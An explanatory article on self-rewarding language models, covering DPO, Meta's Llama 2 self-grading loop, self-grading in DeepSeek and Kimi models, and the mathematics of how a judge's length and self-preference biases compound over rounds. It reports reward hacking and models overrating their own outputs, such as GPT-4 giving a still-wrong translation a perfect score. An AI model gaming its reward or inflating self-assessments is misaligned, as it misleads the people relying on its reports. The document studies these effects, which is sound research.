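# How biases build up when a language model repeatedly judges and trains on its own answers

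## What happens when a language model grades and trains on its own answers?

A self-rewarding language model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them, and is then trained to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers repeat this cycle with the updated model. Each cycle is a *round*, which many papers call an iteration. The *policy* is the model that writes the answers, and the *judge* is the model that grades them. In a self-rewarding loop, they are the same network.

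The method saves much human labour, but it depends on the quality of the judge. A judge may overrate answers that are long, flattering or in its own style. In most preference training, the judge does not change, so these biases stay fixed, but a self-rewarding loop also trains the judge, so they may grow, shrink or stay the same.

### Training on human preferences

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then train it on sample answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and after that they train it on preferences. To record a preference, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. These comparisons are often easier to collect than expert answers. The prompt, the two answers and the mark form a preference pair.

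The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a number, with higher numbers for the answers people preferred. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two rewards into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

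Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the answers and *r* is the reward. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%.

Training then adjusts the policy to increase its reward minus a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, which is normally the policy as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, say the penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and because the policy can otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

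The same researchers found a way to do without the reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the known result that the ideal policy under the penalised objective is the reference model with each answer's probability reweighted by its reward.

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the values on the right still need scaling to make the probabilities add up to one. Suppose one answer has a reward 0.2 higher than another. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy makes the odds of the first answer against the second about 7.4 times what they are under the reference model. With β at 1, it makes them only about 1.2 times as high. A small β therefore lets the policy move far from the reference model for a small gain in reward.

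The formula also works backwards. Given a policy and a reference model, one can compute the reward for which that policy would be ideal, apart from an unknown constant. The constant is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison. Putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad h(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

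In this formula, *y_w* is the preferred answer, *y_l* is the rejected one, and the average runs over all the pairs. Given the prompt, the policy in training assigns an answer the probability π_θ, and the reference model assigns it π_ref. The quantity *h* = β log(π_θ/π_ref) is the answer's *implicit reward*. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less likely. Training raises the implicit reward of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and has the strongest effect on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The loss has no separate penalty term because, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the constraint is built in through the reference model.

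DPO uses the preference label on each pair of answers without checking it. Rafailov and colleagues had human preferences in mind, but the calculation is the same whether a person or a language model supplies the label.

### One round on Llama 2 70B

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University (2024) had the model supply its own rewards during training. They argued that human performance may limit what a separate reward model can learn from human preferences, and that a frozen reward model cannot improve along with the language model it is used to train. They started from Meta's open-weight Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters.

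Human judgement enters at the beginning, through two sets of seed data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations ranked by humans. The first set holds 3,200 prompts with highly ranked human answers, and the second holds 1,630 examples of grading. Open Assistant contains no written grades, so the team fine-tuned a model on the first set, used it to write justifications and scores, and kept those that ranked the answers in the same order as the humans had. Many of the scores were 4, so the team discarded some of those examples to even out the spread. Supervised fine-tuning on both sets produced the first model, M1.

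From then on M1 graded its own work. A separate, fixed model (Llama 2-Chat 70B) wrote new prompts in the manner of the seed prompts, and M1 wrote four answers to each. It then scored every answer with a grading prompt that adds up to five points:

1. The answer is relevant and gives some information.
2. It deals with a substantial part of the question.
3. It answers the basic elements of the question in a useful way.
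4. It is clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, direct, comprehensive and well organised.
5. It is tailored to the question, shows expert knowledge and contains nothing extraneous.

The judge writes a justification of up to 100 words before it gives the score. The prompt's wording matters a great deal. A model fine-tuned only on the first seed set agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with this prompt, but on only 26.6% with another five-point prompt that described the scores as separate bands of quality. The fourth point is given for style as well as substance, so the instructions already included some preference for an assistant's style, apart from any bias of the model's own.

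Scores vary from one reading to the next, so M1 graded each answer three times and the team took the average. Here is how that might go for one prompt, "Why do leaves change colour in autumn?", with invented scores:

| Answer | Three grades | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 3 | 3.67 |
| B | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 |
| C | 5, 4, 5 | 4.67 |
| D | 2, 3, 2 | 2.33 |

The answers with the highest and lowest average scores become a preference pair, with C preferred to D. Answers A and B are not used. If all four averages had been equal, the prompt would have produced no pair.

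DPO then trains the model on the pair. If the reference model is the model at the start of the round, both implicit rewards begin at zero, and the loss on this pair is log 2, or 0.69. If training then makes C ten times more likely and D ten times less likely, the implicit rewards become about +0.23 and −0.23 at β = 0.1, the value Yuan and colleagues used, and the loss falls to 0.49. The pair also has less effect on the model's updates than it did at first, because the model now orders the two answers correctly.

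By this stage, the training data no longer includes the scores, so a pair scored 4.67 to 2.33 counts exactly as much as one scored 4.00 to 3.67, a margin that a single changed grade could produce. The data also doesn't record why an answer won. DPO makes correct explanations more likely if C got its high marks for explaining chlorophyll correctly, but it makes a confident tone more likely if C got them for sounding confident.

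The first self-graded round used 3,964 pairs to train M1 into M2. M2 then wrote and graded its own answers, which gave 6,942 pairs for training M3. Each round started from the previous round's model instead of the original one, which is called continued training. Every 200 training steps, the team used Anthropic's Claude 2 to compare the latest answers with the previous ones and decide when to stop, so the process did not rely entirely on the model's own judgments.

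### What the rounds achieved

Yuan and colleagues tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares each answer with one by GPT-4 Turbo. They also used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to multi-turn questions out of 10, and GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems with known answers.

| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | MT-Bench, overall | MT-Bench: maths, code, reasoning | GSM8K |
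|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Seed data only | 9.94% | 6.78 | 3.83 | 60.27 |
| M2 | One self-graded round | 15.38% | 7.01 | 4.05 | 59.29 |
| M3 | Two self-graded rounds | 20.44% | 7.25 | 4.17 | 57.70 |

The win rate doubled, and M3 ranked above Claude 2 and an earlier version of GPT-4 on the leaderboard at the time. In direct comparisons on 256 other prompts, again with GPT-4 as the evaluator, M2 beat M1 on 55.5% and lost on 11.7%, while M3 beat M2 on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. The paper counts three iterations, but the first is only fine-tuning on seed data. This widely cited result therefore rests on two rounds of self-grading, which is very little evidence for predicting what would happen by a tenth.

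GPT-4 is also a language model and may share the judge's faults, so three of the researchers compared answers themselves. For each of 50 prompts, they judged each model's answer against one from a baseline fine-tuned only on the human answers, without knowing which model had written which. The majority decided the winner. Later models won by larger margins, in line with GPT-4's verdicts. Blind judging makes this better evidence than the benchmark alone, but 50 prompts is a small sample and the researchers were judging a system they had built.

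The gains were also uneven. The win rate on AlpacaEval rose in most categories but not in mathematics or logical reasoning. Accuracy on GSM8K, which is scored without a model's judgment, fell by about two and a half points over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. They also point to the seed prompts, which contain few reasoning tasks. Over the same rounds, the judge's agreement with human rankings rose slightly. The answers also grew much longer, which the researchers name as a possible factor in the win rates.

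They call the results preliminary, with three iterations in a single setting and no safety evaluation, and they expect the improvement to level off in realistic use. They leave open whether the loop permits *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

### Other sources of the grade

A model can also reward itself through the implicit reward, which needs no grading prompt or written justification. Once a model has been through DPO, anyone with access to it and its reference model can compute β log(π_θ/π_ref) for any new answer and rank answers by the result. This method has no stated criteria, so whatever the earlier training pairs favoured, on purpose or by accident, carries over into the new ranking.

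A third source is majority agreement, which suits questions with short final answers. The model solves the same problem many times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If 11 of 16 attempts at a sum end in 42, those 11 attempts get the reward. Style and length don't directly affect the count, but if the model makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, the mistake is rewarded. The method is also of little use for letters or essays, because no two attempts come out the same.

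All three differ from training against a separate, frozen reward model, and repetition alone does not explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues took their multi-round scheme from earlier work that ran DPO in rounds with a fixed outside reward model. A frozen judge gives the same answer about the same score in round one and round ten, so a rising average means that the policy's answers now score higher by a fixed standard. The policy may have raised its scores by exploiting the judge's errors, which is one of the dangers the reference model is there to limit. When the policy is its own judge, the standard changes as the policy trains, so an average of 4.2 in one round is not comparable with an average of 4.2 in the next.

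### Self-grading in production models

Large developers now use self-grading to train released models, mainly for tasks where no test or answer key can determine whether an answer is good. Two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), have published the fullest accounts.

The "Self-Rewarding" section of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek used the model's own votes on answers to general questions as feedback, with additional written principles to steer the votes. The model voted on the quality of answers, which is different from counting how many answers agree. The report credits the method with notable gains in subjective evaluations, but the section doesn't give the number of votes or an error rate.

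DeepSeek calls this the constitutional AI approach, after a method that Anthropic published in 2022, but the two methods differ. In Constitutional AI, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, a language model gives feedback for training a separate reward model, which then stays fixed while the policy learns from it.

Moonshot's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) gives much more detail. The model first learns to judge from a mix of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, it writes several answers to a prompt and then, as critic, compares them in pairs against lists of written criteria. Some criteria are general, such as clarity and natural conversational flow, while human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of task. To prevent reward hacking, an answer may not open by complimenting the user or the question, or explain why it is a good answer. Some criteria can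 be mandatory, but the critic may weigh the rest against what the report calls its "internal priors", and this is an obvious place for the model's own leanings to enter.

K2 differs from the DPO loop in two ways that bear on how biases develop. First, its training objective penalises distance from the previous version of the policy, so the reference point moves with the model. Second, the critic keeps learning during training from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Moonshot reasons that a critic that keeps learning what a correct solution looks like will also judge essays and advice better. This is plausible, but the description of the method includes no measurement of the critic's accuracy on open-ended tasks at any point in training.

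The report discloses one bias. Its criteria penalise hedging phrases and favour a single clear recommendation, and Moonshot warns that this may lead the model to overstate its certainty when caution would be more fitting. This bias comes from the written criteria, so even a perfectly impartial judge who followed them would show it.

Moonshot's next report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), extends model-written grades from chat to coding agents, search agents and the making of documents and other artefacts. The grades supplement correctness checks where these exist, and the developers use several alternative sets of criteria so that the policy cannot adapt to just one. The section on rewards does not specify whether the judge is the policy itself or a separate copy. Moonshot released a newer model, *Kimi K3* (2026), in July.

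DeepSeek has gone furthest in merging the roles of judge and writer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for tasks that are hard to verify, the company stopped using conventional reward models, which output a single number. Instead, the policy network judges answers against written criteria, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge and write together. DeepSeek does this while training specialist models for separate domains, then distils what they have learned in a later stage. According to the report, the joint training makes the scoring highly robust and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. The report's description of the method gives no figures to support either claim. It includes no accuracy for the judge, no test for self-preference or length bias, and no comparison of early and late grades. The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, so this kind of loop now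 runs on a model more than twenty times the size of the one Yuan and colleagues used.

Other developers use a separate model as the judge. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), on an agent that writes long research reports, describes a dedicated judge trained on a stronger model's scores and explanations. This was mainly to reduce cost, because grading one report against every criterion with a large model would take dozens of calls. The developers also found that strong models and human experts agreed less often on whether a report *partly* met a criterion, so they removed the middle grade and rewarded a report only if it fully met the criterion.

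The research paper *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (October 2026) limits self-grading in another way. A coding agent compares pairs of its own attempts at a programming task, but only attempts whose code has passed all the tests. As judge, the agent must choose the attempt with better debugging and editing and ignore the quality of the writing. A biased judge can favour a worse way of working, but it cannot get a failed solution accepted. The researchers also checked the judge during training, which the production reports do not describe doing, by comparing 200 of its verdicts with those of Kimi K2.5 every ten steps. Agreement stayed at around 0.6 to 0.7 in macro F1, where 1 is perfect, with some decline late in training, while the agent's performance on programming tasks continued to improve.

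## Why would a small bias grow from one round to the next?

A judge that slightly overrates length can make answers longer every round, even if the judge itself never changes. Training moves the policy towards longer answers, and the next round starts from that policy. How much longer they get depends partly on the judge, but more on which model serves as the reference. An idealised calculation with invented numbers shows why, though real loops differ from it in several ways.

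### A constant bias, applied five times

Suppose the judge's reward for an answer *y* is the answer's true quality *q* plus an error that depends on some feature *f*, such as its length in characters:

$$r(y) = q(y) + b\,f(y)$$

The number *b* is the size of the bias, and a fair judge would have *b* = 0. Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal policy gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; e^{\,q(y)/\beta}\; e^{\,b f(y)/\beta}$$

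The last factor is the work of the bias. To see what it does, assume that answer lengths under the reference model follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and variance *s*², and that length has nothing to do with quality. The new distribution of lengths is then

$$p_{\text{new}}(f) \;\propto\; e^{-\frac{(f-m)^2}{2s^2} + \frac{b f}{\beta}} \;\propto\; e^{-\frac{(f-m-bs^2/\beta)^2}{2s^2}}$$

This is another normal distribution with the same spread, but its mean is higher by *bs*²/β. A larger bias or a wider variety of lengths increases the shift, and a stronger penalty β reduces it. (If longer answers also tend to be better or worse, that correlation adds a shift of its own, and a condition of this kind matters for flattery too.)

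Suppose the average answer is 1,000 characters long, with a standard deviation *s* of 300, and *b* is 0.0002 points per character. An answer that is 300 characters longer than another gets an extra 0.06 of a point, which is almost nothing on a five-point scale. But with β at 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer against the shorter one by *e*^0.6, or about 1.8. The average length rises by 0.0002 × 300² / 0.1 = 180 characters.

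The result of the second round depends on the reference model. If developers replace it with the newest policy, the second round starts at 1,180 characters and adds another 180. If they keep the original reference, the second round is the same problem as the first, so it also ends at 1,180. The table also shows what happens if the judge's bias itself grows by 20% a round.

| Round | Reference replaced, constant bias | Original reference kept, constant bias | Reference replaced, growing bias | Original reference kept, growing bias |
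|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,180 | 1,180 | 1,180 | 1,180 |
| 2 | 1,360 | 1,180 | 1,396 | 1,216 |
| 3 | 1,540 | 1,180 | 1,655 | 1,259 |
| 4 | 1,720 | 1,180 | 1,966 | 1,311 |
| 5 | 1,900 | 1,180 | 2,340 | 1,373 |

In this example, replacing the reference each round lengthens answers more than the growth of the bias does. With a constant bias and a moving reference, the average answer is 1,900 characters after five rounds, a length the original model reached or exceeded about once in 740 attempts. If the original reference stays in place, the average is only 1,373 characters, even after the bias has doubled. When the reference moves with the policy, the penalty applies only to the latest step, not to the total distance from the original model.

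Five rounds with a moving reference have the same effect as one round with β divided by five. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved a result of this form for a different kind of loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They studied generators, such as image models, that repeatedly train on whichever of their own outputs users pick. If users choose from a very large number of candidates, *t* rounds are equivalent to one round of RLHF with β = 1/*t*, so repetition weakens the penalty without anyone deciding to weaken it.

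The reference can also be a blend of the original model and the latest policy. If the blend gives equal weight to their log-probabilities, the average length rises to 1,180, 1,270 and then 1,315, and levels off at 1,360. With 90% weight on the latest policy, it levels off at 2,800. Any fixed pull towards the original model limits how far a constant bias can build up, though the limit may be high. Similarly, Ferbach and colleagues found that when they mixed a constant share of reference data into every round, the expected reward still rose above its starting level, but the distance from the reference stayed bounded.

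*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) also treats the reference as adjustable, using a number between 0 and 1 to set how closely the reference tracks the current model. In its analysis, if preferences run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, iterated DPO can keep rotating among the answers without settling, which cannot happen in the length example.

Five rounds multiply the effect of *q* by five as well as the effect of *b*, so in this model a constant bias does not become worse relative to quality. The loop here is exactly as harmful as one long training run against the same slightly biased judge.

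### When the reward comes from the model's own probabilities

With a grading prompt, it is an open question whether training the policy also changes the judge's bias. With implicit rewards, it follows from the algebra. Let *L* be the log-ratio inside an answer's implicit reward, measured against the original model. If the next round trains on this reward with the same β, and the current policy is the new reference, then apart from a constant

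$$L_{\text{next}} = L + L = 2L$$

One *L* comes from the reference, which already contains everything learned so far, and the other comes from the reward, which adds the same changes again. If the reference is still the original model, only the reward contributes, so *L* does not change.

In the length example, suppose an ordinary judge adds the first 180 characters and implicit rewards are used from then on. With a moving reference, the average length grows from 1,180 characters to 1,360, 1,720, 2,440 and then 3,880 by round five. With the original reference, it stays at 1,180, provided that training uses the same β as the reward. Training with half that β doubles *L* each round even with a fixed reference, and training with twice that β halves it.

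In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) replace the reference each round and measure the reward against the model from one round earlier, instead of the original. The reward then covers only the latest step, so in the ideal case each round adds the same amount, giving 1,180, 1,360, 1,540 and so on. They expected length bias to compound in self-rewarding loops because training reinforces long winning answers in the next round, so they added a length penalty and mixed some of the original human preference data back into every round.

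*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) measures the reward against the original model throughout. It also points out that, with self-reward, if the new model only has to reproduce the old model's reward gaps, the old model is already a perfect solution. Training then changes nothing, as in the standstill above.

### Why real loops do not follow the formula

Real loops do change under such conditions, mostly because they keep rankings and discard scores. The ideal formula requires the size of the difference between two answers' scores, such as 0.06 points, but the preference pairs that Yuan and colleagues used record only which answer won. The DPO loss on such a pair always falls as the gap in implicit reward between the two answers widens, so no finite gap minimizes it.

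The pull on the pair weakens as the gap widens. In the earlier example about autumn leaves, it falls from 0.50 to 0.39, where 1 is the maximum. Replacing the reference model resets the gap to zero and the pull to 0.50. A moving reference therefore lets the policy move further in this setting too, but how far depends on the number of training steps, which early stopping can reduce, as in Yuan and colleagues' loop.

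When a judge ranks answers, a small bias also matters more if the answers are close in quality. Suppose the judge gives one answer in a pair an extra 0.06 points because it is 300 characters longer. Those points are irrelevant if one answer is a full point better than the other, but they decide the result if the two are equally good. If the difference in true quality varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the longer answer wins about 55% of the time. If the model improves until that standard deviation is only 0.05 points, the same judge picks the longer answer about 88% of the time. So a constant bias can have a larger effect in later rounds because the answers have become more alike in quality.

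The shift per round tends to shrink as the model's answers become less varied. The normal distribution in the example keeps the same spread forever, but no real policy does. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the guaranteed gain in each round is proportional to the variance of the (exponentiated) reward, and that this variance shrinks to zero. Their loop ends with only the answers that have the highest reward the starting model could reach. In the length example, if the standard deviation falls from 300 to 150 characters, the shift per round falls from 180 to 45.

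However, answers may stop improving in quality before they stop getting longer. Once the answer to a simple factual question is correct and clear, it can hardly get better, but it can nearly always get longer. In later rounds, the model's bias toward longer answers may therefore largely determine which answers it selects.

### Three ways for an error to build up

Longer answers in every round are therefore weak evidence that the judge is getting worse, because a constant bias also produces them as long as the reference moves or training continues. Testing whether the bias has grown requires giving the judge from each round the same set of answers and comparing the grades. The length of new answers isn't enough to tell, because less variety among them can hide a growing bias, and smaller differences in quality can make a constant bias look like it is growing.

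Random labelling errors build up more slowly than a steady bias because some of them cancel out. Suppose a judge is noisy but unbiased, and each round randomly moves the average answer length up or down by 180 characters. With a moving reference, the typical distance from the starting length after five rounds is about 400 characters, compared with 900 for a steady bias. In a self-rewarding loop, though, the model trained on these errors is also the next judge. If training on a few accidental wins for long answers teaches it to rate long answers higher, the random error becomes a bias that later rounds won't tend to cancel.

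Wang and colleagues think this is a serious problem for small models. When two answers are equally good, the loop still has to rank one above the other, and DPO trains the model as if that ranking were correct. In their experiments with a Llama 3 model of roughly 7 billion parameters, average accuracy on five sets of questions with known answers rose from 80.24% to 80.99% in the first self-graded round, then fell to 68.59% by the fifth. A version that gave less weight to the rankings when successive judges disagreed ended at 82.73%.

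The weaker Llama 2 gives a clearer comparison. Two rounds of training on its own labels lowered its average from 49.35% to 40.08%, while two rounds with labels from an outside reward model, supplemented with the known answers, raised it to 59.35%. Both runs had the same number of rounds, so the difference came from the labels. The comparison doesn't show whether the bad labels were random mistakes or were biased in the same direction.

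*TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes how the reference model can carry such errors forward. If noisy preferences have pulled the policy away from what people prefer, and that policy becomes the next reference, the next round's objective contains the error from the start. This argument is about the loss function and does not measure how large the effect is.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tests why bias grows under majority voting by training a model on correct labels, on labels from its own majority votes, and on majority-vote labels with the wrong ones removed. With unfiltered majority-vote labels, the model improved at first and then deteriorated rapidly, and the accuracy of its labels kept falling before the collapse. Without the wrong labels, its performance stayed stable. The model could evidently learn from its own votes without collapsing as long as the votes were right. But removing the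 wrong labels requires knowing the correct answers, which training on majority votes was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The argument that self-rewarding corrects itself

However, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a theory in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* of why these loops improve steadily instead of degenerating. They conclude that repeated rounds free the model from a poor start, and they describe this as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases.

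Their loop uses a very simple reward, the logarithm of the probability that the current policy gives to the answer:

$$r_t(y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

The policy gets a higher reward for answers it was already likely to write, with no grading prompt and no comparison with an earlier model. The current policy is also the reference, so the reference changes every round.

The theory measures a starting model by its *condition number* κ₀, the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. A model that gives its favourite answer a probability of 50% on every prompt has a condition number of 2, and one that gives it 1% has a condition number of 100. Fu and colleagues first prove that one round can fail if this number is large compared with the number of training examples. They then bound the failure rate after *T* rounds, leaving out constants and logarithmic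 factors:

$$P\big[\pi_T(y_T^* \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{u + v}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}}, \qquad u = c^{-1/2}, \qquad v = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+(nc)^{1/2}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

*y*\*_T is the final model's most likely answer, and *n* is the number of examples per round. The margin γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely, and *c* is the lowest probability that the model assigns to its most likely answer on any prompt in any round. With δ at 0.1, the left side is the share of prompts on which the final model assigns its most likely answer a probability of 90% or less. Dependence on the starting model decays in the sense that κ₀ appears only in the term *v*, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

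The result fits the common pattern of quick early gains followed by a plateau, and the benefit is real. If a model's most likely answer is correct but has a probability of only 40%, the model will give a different answer 60% of the time when sampling. Raising the probability of that answer therefore makes the model more accurate.

### Convergence to what?

"Failure" in this theorem means that the model is undecided. The bound does not include true quality, the *q* of the length example, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time counts as a complete success. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds do not aim to fit any outside preference and describe them as making the model internally consistent.

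Their proof contains the exact form of the ideal update, in which the new policy is the old one raised to a power:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

(The proof uses β for the strength of the penalty, as here; the paper's main text writes the strength as 1/β.) Raising probabilities to a power greater than one widens the gaps between them but never changes their order. With β = 1, each round squares them and rescales the results to add up to 100%. For a prompt with three possible answers, this gives:

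| Rounds | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 46.4% | 35.5% | 18.1% |
| 2 | 57.5% | 33.7% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 73.2% | 25.1% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 1.4% | under 0.01% |

Accuracy on this prompt rises from 40% to nearly 99% if A is correct, and falls from 35% to about 1% if B is correct. The outcome now depends on which answer the model initially ranked first, however narrow its lead. A small initial bias towards long or flattering answers would grow in the same way if it determined which answer ranked first.

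Even the claim about exponential decay is weaker than it sounds. The constant *c* is the lowest confidence over all rounds, including the start, so κ₀ cannot exceed 1/*c*. The term that decays is therefore never larger than the term that stays, so removing it can at most halve the bound. The paper also gives a minimum number of rounds, proportional to log(*c*κ₀), for the starting model's influence to become negligible. Since *c*κ₀ is at most 1, that logarithm is zero or negative, and the condition holds before training begins. A very unsure starting model still lowers *c*, which makes the bound worse however many rounds follow.

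*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) arrives at nearly the same mathematics but draws the opposite lesson. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which are rewards for answers that can be checked.) The paper proves that under majority voting the policy converges to the answer that was most common at the start, right or wrong, provided that this answer keeps its lead and gains probability at every step. In the ideal update, each round multiplies that answer's odds by *e*^(1/β).

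They also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time. The reward was the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), which is close to the reward in Fu and colleagues' theory. On 22 of the problems, the model only became more certain of the answer it already favoured. On the other three, training changed whether its top answer was correct, once from right to wrong.

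Training on one problem also affected others, though. Training on any of six problems where the highest-reward attempt was mostly wrong still led the model to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. A model that becomes more decisive on one problem becomes more decisive on others, including those where it leans towards good answers. The answers it favours at the start therefore do not strictly limit its accuracy.

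The log-probability reward also has a length bias. Each additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, so shorter answers tend to score higher. Fu and colleagues avoid this issue in their theory by giving all answers the same length. When He and colleagues rewarded the same small model with the plain probability of its answers, which ranks them in the same order as the log-probability, the answers became much too short.

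Neither theorem covers the kind of loop that Yuan and colleagues built, and He and colleagues explicitly exclude it. A judge that writes out a grade can give top marks to an answer that the policy rarely produces, so the order of the answers can change. The loop can therefore correct a policy that favours a bad answer, which it could not do using log-probability alone. The judge's biases can also promote answers that the policy did not initially favour.

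## Do model judges favour their own answers, and does the favour grow?

Many model judges favour their own answers, but some favour other models' answers instead. Measured self-preference usually shrinks when researchers control for other explanations. There is much less evidence on whether it grows when a model trains on its own grades. The best-known experiment, from 2024, found a widening gap between models' scores for their own work and human scores, but it involved no training.

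### Two meanings of self-preference

Self-preference can mean that a judge rates its own answers above their true quality, or that it rates them above equally good answers by others. A judge that overrates all answers equally does the first but not the second.

To measure overrating, researchers compare the judge's scores with those of people or another trusted standard. If *s*ᵢ is the judge's score for its own answer *i* and *q*ᵢ is the answer's true quality, the bias is the average error:

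$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i, \qquad x_i = s_i - q_i$$

An average can hide lopsided errors. Suppose a judge overrates one answer by 4 points and underrates four others by 1 point each. The bias is zero, but a loop that trains on the highest-scoring answer will tend to pick the overrated one. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, therefore added a second measure, distance skewness:

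$$\text{dSkew} = 1 - \frac{D}{S}$$

*D* is the average gap between two errors, and *S* is the average absolute value of their sum. Both averages cover all pairs, including each error paired with itself. The result is 0 if the errors are balanced around zero and 1 if the judge overrates every answer by the same amount. In the example it is 0.375.

The second meaning requires a comparison with other models' answers. Counting how often a judge picks its own answer is not enough, because that answer may be better.

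### Overrating that grew without training

Xu and colleagues studied self-refinement, in which a model writes an answer, criticises it and then revises it. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini, Llama 2 7B, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE, all now several generations old, over up to ten steps. The tasks were translating into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, writing a text that contained about 30 given words, and solving mathematics problems. A model kept a revision only if it scored the new version higher than the old one.

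Each translation started at 0 (perfect) and lost 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major error, down to a minimum of −25. Most tests used an automatic comparison with a reference translation instead of human raters. All six models overrated their own translations, and the overrating tended to grow with further steps.

As a check, a graduate student scored 50 Yoruba translations per model from the start and from step ten:

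| Model | Model's own score | Human score | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −6.92 → −0.52 | −15.0 → −15.1 | 8.06 → 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | −2.61 → −0.03 | −22.2 → −21.9 | 19.6 → 21.9 |
| Gemini | −8.92 → −0.72 | −17.3 → −18.3 | 9.62 → 17.6 |

Gemini's average scores imply a starting bias of about 8.4, not the 9.62 that the paper gives, but the bias still roughly doubles. By step ten, all three models rated their translations as nearly perfect, while the human scores had hardly changed. GPT-3.5's bias rose least because the scores it gave itself started near the top of the scale and had little room to rise.

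One Yoruba sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 turned them into four rats and reversed the course of the disease:

| Version | GPT-4's translation | Human score | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | "At this point, we have four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes" | −11 | −11 |
| Revision 1 | "Currently, we have four healthy rats that have developed diabetes" | −12 | −10 |
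| Revision 2 | "Presently, we have four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes" | −11 | 0 |

When GPT-4 revised the translation using its own feedback, it changed the phrasing and left both mistakes in place, yet it raised its score from −11 to a perfect 0. GPT-4 was able to fix the mistakes when a separate model with access to the correct translation pointed them out. It did so in two revisions, and the human score rose to −1.

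The gap could also grow while the answers improved. In the word task, GPT-3.5 included all the required words about 2% of the time at first and about 20% by around the fifth step, but its own estimate of its success rose much faster.

### Selection widens the gap even if the judge stays the same

The model's weights were fixed during these ten steps, so training did not change the judge. The rule for keeping revisions is a simpler cause. Suppose a judge is noisy but unbiased, and all revisions are equally good. The model keeps only the revisions that happen to score high, so its score rises over the steps while quality stays the same.

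Another test by Xu and colleagues shows how much such selection can increase bias. They had three models write several translations of each Yoruba sentence and pick the best by their own scores, as in the first half of a self-rewarding round. Llama 2's bias was 8.75 when it wrote only one translation, 14.1 when it chose from four and 20.9 when it chose from 32. Mixtral's bias rose from 12.4 to 18.5, despite a dip at four candidates, and DeepSeekMoE's rose from 14.8 to 18.5. If grades contain random errors, the highest-scoring of four equally good answers will on average score too high by about one standard deviation of those errors, and the highest-scoring of 32 by about two.

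A fixed judge's errors have more effect when selection is stronger, which describes this result better than the paper's term, amplification of self-bias. The effect still matters for training because the overrated winners become the preferred answers in the preference pairs.

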